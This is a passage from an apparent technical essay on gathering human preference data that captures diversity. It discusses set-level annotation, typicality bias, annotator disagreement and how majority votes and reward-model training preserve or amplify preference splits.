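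The generators are out of date, but the question is still a good template for questions about text. It gives annotators a reason to want options without telling them to reward variety. A designer could ask annotators which set of five coffee jokes they would rather send to a colleague who has to pick one for a café's chalkboard.

### Judgments of variety

In other studies, annotators judge only how varied a set is. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, first tested annotators on sets with a known answer. For example, annotators compared roses in eight colours with eight kinds of red flower, and the correct answer was the roses because they had more colours.

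When the question did not mention colour, annotators were right 30% of the time with sets of four images and 27% of the time with sets of eight. Mentioning colour raised accuracy to 82.5% for sets of four, but only to 53% for sets of eight. Asking annotators to count the colours in each set before choosing raised accuracy for sets of eight to 78%.

When no attribute is named, annotators who are asked "Which set is more varied?" have to decide what kind of variety counts, and they may decide differently from the researchers and from each other. A set of eight different red flowers, for example, varies in type of flower but not in color. The low scores without a named attribute therefore don't mean that people can't see variety.

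Twenty annotators compared sets of eight images from five generators, with the attribute named and the counting step included. Agreement was above 0.8, and each comparison took 32 seconds on average. No generator did significantly better than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1. High agreement is a reasonable goal here because the number of colours in a set is close to a matter of fact.

In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) let users name the kind of variation they wanted. For a picture of a dog in a park, one user asked for different breeds. Separate raters saw two sets of four images and scored each set from 1 to 10 on variation of the requested kind and, separately, on how well it matched the prompt. They judged the sets from the researchers' own method more varied than a competitor's in 64% to 96% of cases, depending on the competitor and the image generator. The second score lets researchers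 detect when a method gains variety by ignoring the prompt.

### What people have judged in text

The human study in *Verbalized Sampling* compared how varied models' texts were when prompts asked for one response at a time, a list of responses, or a list with a probability for each response. For each task, 30 annotators rated 90 pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 ("very similar") to 4 ("very dissimilar"). Zhang and colleagues told them to look at style in poems, plot in stories, and the set-up and punchline in jokes.

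| | One at a time | List | List with probabilities | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 0.54 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 0.87 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 0.86 |

The prompt with probabilities produced the most varied pairs in all three tasks, but for jokes, asking only for a list accounted for nearly all of the gain. Annotators judged only two texts at a time and did not say whether having both was useful, so two dissimilar but unfunny jokes could have scored a 4. The study is therefore a check on automatic diversity scores, not a source of preference data.

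*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) describes an older dataset with larger sets. Crowdworkers wrote several responses to the same prompt, varying either the content or only the wording. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one set that varied only the wording contained five ways of saying "not much". Other workers rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5, and these ratings separated the two kinds of set much better than the automatic measures of the time did.

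The dataset would be awkward for studying typicality bias. Workers made the low-variety sets by choosing one of their own responses and paraphrasing it. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that in the story task they tended to choose specific or dramatic endings, which a base model predicts less well. The low-variety sets therefore contain responses that are less typical, and an annotator who prefers these sets may like either the repetition or the drama.

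Later studies also asked people to compare sets of text, but again only for variety. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), five annotators chose the more diverse of two sets of sentences, with an agreement score of 0.45. GPT-4o made the same choice as an annotator 80.6% of the time on average. In a small study in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), people compared four responses from each of two models, mainly to check an automated judge.

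I found no public dataset in which people choose the more useful of two sets of text responses. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments on open-ended prompts, but their annotators judged only single responses or pairs of single responses.

A designer can recover part of the missing information from ordinary ratings if the dataset records who gave each one. Suppose the same 25 people rate 15 jokes. For any set of five jokes, the designer can count how many people rated at least one of them 4 or higher. Scoring sets by this count favors those that serve different tastes. The count doesn't measure whether a set meets one person's wish for five different ideas, because a rater who likes all five versions of the police-report joke counts the same as one who likes five different jokes.

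### The cost of reading many responses

Comparing two sets of five means reading ten responses instead of two. At 240 words a minute, two 20-word jokes take 10 seconds to read and ten take 50. For 200-word answers, the time rises from under two minutes to more than eight. People take in images much faster than text, so the 32 and 106 seconds in the image studies don't reliably indicate how long judging text would take.

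Annotators also have to remember what they have read. Tevet and Berant found in a pilot that people struggled to judge the diversity of sets with more than ten responses. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied what people notice when they look at many responses together. Participants acted as game designers and read short descriptions of fantasy monsters and places. They saw these in both a plain list and a graph that merged shared words, so that each response became a path through it.

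| Task | People in the analysis | More accurate display | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more varied | 36 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about 20 responses to one prompt | 26 | List | 6 points |
| Compare 20 responses to each of two prompts | 40 | List | 10 points |

With the list, people were better at details, such as which name came up most often or which prompt had produced a particular sentence, but worse at judging overall variety, which a set-level question is meant to capture. One participant complained of having to "remember what you read 20 lines ago". The reading load also affected who finished. The analysis of the 20-response task excluded 18 of the 44 participants because they had not completed it with both displays, mostly for lack of time.

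The answer key for the variety task may be wrong for some pairs, because Reif and colleagues counted the set generated at the higher temperature as more varied even though the temperatures differed by only 0.1. A graph is also a doubtful choice for collecting preferences. It works best for short texts with similar wording and becomes unreadable when responses differ a lot, and annotators still need the full text to judge whether a joke is funny.

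Annotators would have less to read if the two sets shared most of their responses. For example, they could read four jokes and then choose which of two others to add as the fifth, which means reading six jokes instead of ten. Their choice would show which joke adds more to the set. No published study appears to have collected text preferences this way.

### Defining "varied" and excluding bad responses

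Naming the kind of variety helps only if annotators can recognise it. Tevet and Berant asked people to rate variety of content and variety of form separately, and concluded that people could not do this effectively. Albuquerque and colleagues had more success with attributes such as colour and material, probably largely because these are more concrete. For jokes, "How many different punchlines are there?" should therefore work better than "How diverse is the content?"

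Even with a clear definition, bad responses can make a set look varied. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) shows a varied set of four car pictures, one of which is almost entirely black. Albuquerque and colleagues point out that a generator could score highly for diversity by producing random noise.

Workers in Tevet and Berant's pilot made the opposite mistake, giving low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written. The researchers therefore had workers rate the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when judging diversity.

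For preference data, it makes more sense to count only good responses. Annotators could mark the jokes they would consider using, then count the different ideas among them. Five good versions of the police-report joke would score 1, as would one good joke and four incoherent ones. Three good jokes with different punchlines would score 3. The marks would also give the developer a judgment of each response, with little extra work for annotators.

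### From a judgment about a set to a training signal

A developer could train a reward model on annotators' choices between sets by giving each set a score, R, and using the Bradley–Terry formula to predict which of two sets an annotator will prefer. The chat model would then generate several responses to a prompt and receive a single reward, R, for the whole set.

A single reward for a whole set doesn't show which responses helped. One solution is to credit each response with its marginal contribution, the amount R would fall without it. This table uses the earlier example and takes R to be the share of people who find something they want.

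| Set | R | Credit for each A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.6 | 0 | – |
| A, B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A, A, B | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |

A repeated answer gets no credit because the set would be just as useful without it. Suppose the model generates two responses independently, each with probability p of being A. An A gets credit only if the other response is B, so its average credit is 0.6(1 − p). The average for a B is 0.4p. The two averages are equal when p is 0.6, so without a KL penalty, training would settle at that value.

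| How the model produces two responses | Chance that each is A | People who find something they want |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 60% |
| Independently, after ordinary preference training with β = 0.1 | 98% | 61% |
| Independently, after training on sets of two | 60% | 76% |
| Together, as one A and one B | – | 100% |

For sets of two, the best probability of producing A happens to match the share of people who want A. For sets of five, it falls to about 53%, because a larger set is likely to include an A even if the model produces A less often. A developer who trains on sets of five but shows users one response at a time would give them the minority's answer almost half the time.

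In the bottom row, the model must write both responses in one output, so that it can avoid repeating itself. In T-DIG, a language model likewise writes a set of prompts together, and an image generator turns each into a picture. The language model is rewarded for variation of the requested kind and penalized for overlong prompts, pictures that match the original prompt poorly, and pictures that a model of human preferences scores below the generator's usual level. Across four image generators, T-DIG more than doubled a measure of the requested variation, while the match with the prompt fell by less than 2%.

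That training did not use the raters' 1-to-10 scores. Khanuja and colleagues measured variation with a model trained on human judgments of how similar images are. Two older papers describe similar ways to learn a measure of variety from people. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023), people make two-way choices about which items are more alike. In *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), they pick the most similar pair and the most different pair from three items. Applied to text, either method would require much less reading than comparing two sets of five, but a developer would still need separate judgments of quality.

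### Methods that calculate diversity automatically

Several training methods have a set-level reward but use no human judgments of sets:

- *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to give several answers at once and counts how many are on a list of correct answers. This suits questions with known answers, but there is no such list for coffee jokes.
- *SetPO* (2026) adds each response's marginal contribution to the group's diversity to its usual training signal.
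- *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies a quality score by a diversity score.
- *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives credit for diversity only to responses that pass a quality threshold. It measures a response's distance from its nearest neighbour, so one odd response can't make a whole group of near-copies look varied.

Diverse Preference Optimization and DiverseGRPO also calculate diversity automatically.

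The way a method combines quality and diversity scores can change how it ranks responses. Suppose an ordinary joke scores 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for diversity, while a string of nonsense scores 0 for quality and 1 for diversity. Adding the scores gives both a total of 1, but multiplying them gives the joke 0.16 and the nonsense 0.

Automatic measures take little enough compute to run on every training step, but they may reward differences that people don't care about. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for more original metaphors, embedding measures of diversity rose much more clearly than the number of distinct ideas. In the image study by Albuquerque and colleagues, a common diversity score matched people's choice of set about 65% of the time, rising to about 80% when people saw a large difference. Developers could use human judgments of sets to check such measures even if they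 could not afford enough judgments to train a reward model.

If the quality score comes from a reward model trained on ordinary preferences, it will reflect any typicality bias in those preferences. A diversity bonus may offset some of the effect on the language model's outputs, but it does not make the preference data less biased.

### Would judging sets weaken typicality bias?

None of these studies estimated the typicality weight α, so we don't know whether set-level questions reduce it. Annotators might stop favouring stock phrasing once they see how repetitive it is. But they might also choose the set that is easier to read, and having to read ten responses could make that more likely.

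A pilot could test this with the shared-set design. The designer would take pairs of equally good jokes, one stock and one odd, and randomly assign annotators to three groups:

1. Annotators see only the two jokes and choose the better one.
2. Annotators see four varied jokes and choose which of the two to add.
3. Annotators see four stock jokes and choose which of the two to add.

With an α of 0.57 and a gap of 1.0 nats per token, the stock joke should win 64% of the time in the first group. If its win rate falls towards 50% beside four varied jokes as well as beside four stock jokes, thinking about a set seems to weaken the preference for familiar text. If it falls only beside four stock jokes, annotators are probably avoiding repetition while still liking familiar text as much as before. Their judgments would then still be useful for training on sets, but the result would not justify using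 them to score responses one at a time.

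## Recording how preferences are distributed across people and answers

When a chatbot gives each user only one response, variety has to come from answering different requests differently. If 60% of people prefer the police-report joke and 40% prefer the cold-brew joke, the developer has to decide how often the model should tell each one. A dataset that stores only the winning joke doesn't help with this decision because it omits the 60/40 split.

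### Two distributions that are easy to confuse

The 60–40 split describes how preferences vary across people, but asking which joke is better doesn't reveal how often each person thinks the model should tell each joke. Someone who prefers the police-report joke might want it every time, or only one time in five because everybody has heard it.

Researchers have collected plenty of data on how preferences vary across people. Jiang and colleagues gathered 25 judgments per item for Infinity-Chat, and some prompts in Community Alignment each have judgments from at least ten people. Opinion surveys provide more data. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examines two datasets of survey answers and finds that 57% of the question–country pairs in one and 42% in the other had no answer with more than 60% support.

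A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a population does. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) recommends this for simulating a population or piloting a survey, but not where a developer needs tight control over a model's behaviour. A model can match the population overall but be badly wrong about groups within it. In an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), 80% of one group and 20% of another choose an answer, which makes 50% overall. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall 50%.

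A 60–40 split in people's preferences does not show that they want a chatbot to give the two answers in those proportions. *NoveltyBench* (2025) gives the example of asking for the best car to buy. One person would probably repeat the same recommendation, while a population would name many cars. The paper leaves open how much diversity users want and calls for user studies. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) defines a user's ideal distribution as one in which each output's probability is proportional to how acceptable the user finds it, but acknowledges that we typically don't know how to measure acceptability.

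### Asking how often each answer should appear

The most direct attempt to measure such preferences is *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026), a survey of 719 people in the United States about AI-generated images. Participants first estimated the real proportion of men or women in six groups, such as CEOs and nurses, among other questions that hid the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures of one group and said which gender mix was appropriate. Each picture showed ten people, and the mixes ranged from no women to all women.

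The table compares the mix people chose with their own estimate of the real mix. "Typical gender" means the more common gender in each group, and the shares are averages over the six groups.

| Mix chosen | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Same as their estimate | 26% |
| Typical gender in the majority, but by less than they estimated | 24% |
| Typical gender in the majority by more than they estimated, but not alone | 13% |
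| Only the typical gender | 14% |
| Equal numbers | 5% |
| Typical gender in the minority | 12% |

The remaining 6% had not identified the typical gender as the majority, so the researchers left them out of this analysis. Most near misses differed from the person's estimate by only one figure in ten, and some of those people may have forgotten their earlier answer. Richter and colleagues conclude that users mostly want pictures to reflect reality as they perceive it.

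The study measured preferences about the make-up of a single picture, which is closer to a set-level judgment than to one about how often a model should give each answer. The proportion of female CEOs also has a real-world figure to compare against, while the proportion of coffee jokes that should involve the police does not. Asking about frequencies may not avoid typicality bias, since 14% wanted only the typical gender. Richter and colleagues suspect that these people wanted a standard example of the group.

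Some image tools let users set the proportions. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), the user chooses a target, such as equal numbers of each skin tone, and a language model writes a separate prompt for each group. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023) describes a user who wanted images of children of many ethnicities doing science. The tool's equal-shares option also balanced ages, which conflicted with the request for children. A question about proportions should therefore name the attribute that may vary.

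No published study appears to have asked people for such proportions in text. A designer could ask, "Suppose 100 people each ask for a coffee joke. How many should get each of these four jokes?" The wording has to distinguish this from one person asking 100 times, because people may want variety in one case and consistency in the other. When Reif and colleagues interviewed people who work with language models, several needed varied outputs for synthetic data, and one wanted the distribution to match what real people produce.

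For some prompts, a single answer may serve a divided public. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated AI responses on 20 political issues. Responses written from one side's perspective received approval scores of around 0.75 from that side and below 0.5 from the other. If a model picked a side at random for each user, average approval would be below about 0.63. But every issue had at least one response that scored above 0.60 with both sides, and on some issues the best response reached 0.70. A balanced response can thus do about as well on average without giving half the users an answer they dislike, though two jokes are harder to combine into one answer than two political perspectives.

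### How often annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues count a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless they all chose a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

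The rates are not directly comparable. MultiPref's annotators compared responses, while the HelpSteer2 rate is calculated from differences between ratings, with a one-point gap counted as a slight preference. The number of annotators per pair also varied, and a larger panel is more likely to include someone who disagrees.

Zhang and colleagues then examined a sample of diverging pairs by hand. One pair could have several causes:

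| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers attribute most disagreements to individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. This is their interpretation of the annotators' choices, and they did not ask the same annotators to judge the pairs again.

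### What majority votes and filters discard

Many datasets do not record such disagreement. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or combine several judgments into one label. They want developers to release each annotator's answers.

A majority vote can strengthen a shared bias as well as hide disagreement. Suppose each annotator has a 58% chance of choosing the more typical of two equally good jokes. The typical joke then wins 62% of majority votes with three annotators, 65% with five and 79% with 25. Adding annotators therefore strengthens the bias if the dataset keeps only the winner.

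The filter in HelpSteer3-Preference could have a similar effect because it keeps only the three most similar of each pair's three to five judgments. Wang and colleagues used scores from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second response much better), with no zero. They dropped a pair if its three remaining scores spanned more than two points, because they judged that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. For the other pairs, they averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. They kept pairs that rounded to zero in the public dataset but did not train reward models on them.

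The next table applies these rules to annotators who each have a 58% chance of choosing the typical joke and always answer "better" (2 or −2).

| Annotators per pair | Pairs left for training | Typical joke wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 72% |
| 4 | 64% | 68% |
| 5 | 100% | 65% |

With three annotators, the filter keeps only pairs on which all of them agree. With five, at least three must agree, so the filter keeps three matching scores and removes the dissenting ones. The results are the same if every annotator rates their preferred response only "slightly better", because a two-to-one split then rounds to zero.

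Wang and colleagues did not measure typicality, so the filter's effect on it is inferred from the rules. The filter favours typical responses only if most annotators prefer them. If most prefer unusual responses, it favours those, and if annotators are evenly divided, it favours neither. It could also remove more unusual responses than typical ones if annotators disagree more about the unusual ones. Researchers could check this by estimating α on HelpSteer2 before and after applying the filter, because Zhang and colleagues obtained the dataset's individual ratings, including those for pairs that the original release had dropped.

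### Following a 60–40 split into training

Suppose 60 annotators prefer joke A and 40 prefer joke B. A dataset can store this as a win for A or as a probability of 0.6. If d is the gap between the two scores, the Bradley–Terry chance that A wins is σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Reward-model training then minimises one of these losses:

- For a single winner: −log σ(d)
- For the probability: −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(d))

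The first loss keeps falling as the gap d grows, so training on this pair alone would widen the gap without limit. In practice, other pairs and the end of training stop its growth. The second loss is lowest when σ(d) is 0.6, which requires a gap of 0.41. Storing all 100 votes as separate training examples has the same effect.

The table shows how each label affects the chat model, assuming that the base model gives the jokes equal probability and that the reward model trained on the winner stops at 95% confidence.

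| What the dataset stores | Score gap | Model tells joke A, β = 1 | Model tells joke A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.6 | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| A as the winner | 2.94 | 95% | almost 100% |

Recording the split therefore preserves it only if β is large enough.

Real reward models may not learn the split accurately. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's average ratings, then tested it on new pairs of responses. The predicted ratings within a pair differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators had agreed on a winner, and by 0.86 points when most had called a tie. The difference was 1.22 points for diverging pairs, and 1.34 for those with strong preferences on both sides. The researchers found that training on every individual label did not solve the problem.

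A single score per response cannot distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one. A 0.6 probability that people prefer joke A to joke B could mean that 60 people love A and 40 love B, or that all 100 find the jokes nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. These models were better at distinguishing pairs of responses that annotators disagreed about from pairs they agreed about, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

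### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern and colleagues use several reward models instead of one. Their ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the share of reward models that rank A higher matches the share of people who prefer A. If 60% of people prefer A, three of five equally weighted reward models would rank A higher.

They measure error as the squared difference between the two shares. A single reward model that ranks A higher counts as 100% for A, so its error on this pair is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. The five reward models would have an error of zero. Training builds the ensemble one member at a time:

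1. Train the first reward model on the vote shares.
2. Calculate how far the ensemble's predictions are from the vote shares.
3. Train another reward model on those errors and add it.
4. Adjust the weights of all the members, and repeat until the error stops falling.

The developer then trains a separate chat model on each reward model and, for each request, picks one of the chat models at random according to the weights. Even if a low β makes each chat model decisive, the jokes would still come out at about 60–40. If 58% of annotators pick a stock joke over an equally good one, the output would keep that preference without amplifying it to near certainty.

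Halpern and colleagues tested the reward models on four datasets, one of which used model-generated scores instead of human judgments. Two to four reward models were often enough to achieve lower error than any single one could by always siding with the majority. This comparison leaves out a single reward model that predicts probabilities, which could also match a 60–40 split. The researchers used the reward models to rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they did not train the chat models.

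Pairwise data also can't always show how many people like each answer best, and no training method can overcome this. Suppose people split 50–50 on every pair among jokes A, B and C. Half of them might rank the jokes A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that B is nobody's favourite. Or all six possible rankings might be equally common, so that B is the favourite of a third of people. To distinguish these cases, a designer has to ask people to rank the three jokes or pick the best one.

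### When disagreement is noise

Preserving a split makes sense only if the answers reflect real preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many do not. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In the PRISM dataset, one annotator saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

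In the *PluriHarms* dataset (2026), Americans rated how harmful it would be for an AI to fulfil various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues used this dataset to simulate panels of five annotators. They report that removing the more inconsistent half of the annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. This result applies to small panels.

The 18.6% may overstate the effect. The paper's appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent annotators judged, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. These add up to 28, or about 18.7% of the dataset's 150 prompts, so the published figure may combine both comparisons. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts.

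The removed annotators may also have been reliable. The analysis compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts, and it did not use repeated items. Someone who considers some privacy requests harmless and others dangerous would look inconsistent on this measure, even if they would give the same ratings again. The more consistent annotators also rated prompts as more harmful by an average of 13 points out of 100, so removing the others makes the dataset stricter. *PluriHarms* reports that predicting each person's ratings individually was more accurate than predicting a consensus, which would be unlikely if the disagreement were mostly noise.

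### Using repeated items to separate the two

A better test is to show annotators some of the same pairs again. After one round of judgments, a 60–40 split could mean that 60 people always choose A and 40 always choose B, or that 100 people each choose A 60% of the time. A second round can distinguish these cases.

| | Fixed preferences | Everyone chooses A 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Split in each round | 60–40 | 60–40 |
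| Two different people agree | 52% | 52% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 100% | 52% |

If W is how often people agree with themselves and B is how often they agree with each other, then

stable share of the variation = (W − B) / (1 − B)

If W is 76% and B is 52%, the formula gives 0.24/0.48, so half of the variation is real disagreement. The formula assumes that people don't remember their first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a later session. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The designer should also swap the two responses' positions in the repeats, so that someone who always clicks on the left doesn't appear consistent.

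Repeated questions measure how often people agree with themselves more precisely for a whole dataset than for one person. If people agree with themselves 80% of the time, 500 repeats give a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Twenty repeats from one annotator give a standard error of about 9 points, which is weak grounds for discarding that person's work.

Annotators can also be consistent and still have a typicality bias. An annotator who always prefers the stock joke will choose it every time the comparison is repeated, while one who is torn between two good jokes may change their answer. Filtering out inconsistent annotators could therefore increase α, just as filtering out inattentive users could.

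### How many annotators each item needs

If a proportion p of people prefer A, the standard error of the estimate from n annotators is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true 60–40 split:

| Annotators | Standard error | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 points | 65% | – | 35% |
| 10 | 15 points | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| 25 | 10 points | 85% | – | 15% |

Three annotators give almost no information about how preferences split on one pair of answers, and even 25 are too few to reliably distinguish a 60–40 split from a 50–50 one. For a 60–40 split, a standard error of 5 percentage points requires about 96 annotators. These figures assume that the annotators are a random sample of the population whose preferences are being measured. If only five of the 25 belong to a group of interest, the standard error for that group is 22 points.

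Training doesn't need such precise estimates for each pair, because a reward model learns from many pairs at once. Halpern and colleagues prove that having few annotators adds the same constant to every ensemble's expected calibration error, so it doesn't change which ensemble is best on average. It does make the measured error too high. If every pair had a true 60–40 split, a perfect ensemble would have a measured error of 0.08 with three annotators per pair and about 0.01 with 25.

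A designer could therefore collect one or two judgments on most pairs for training, and 25 or more on each of a few hundred randomly chosen pairs to check whether the trained model's answers match the split among people. Choosing these pairs at random avoids leaving out contested ones.
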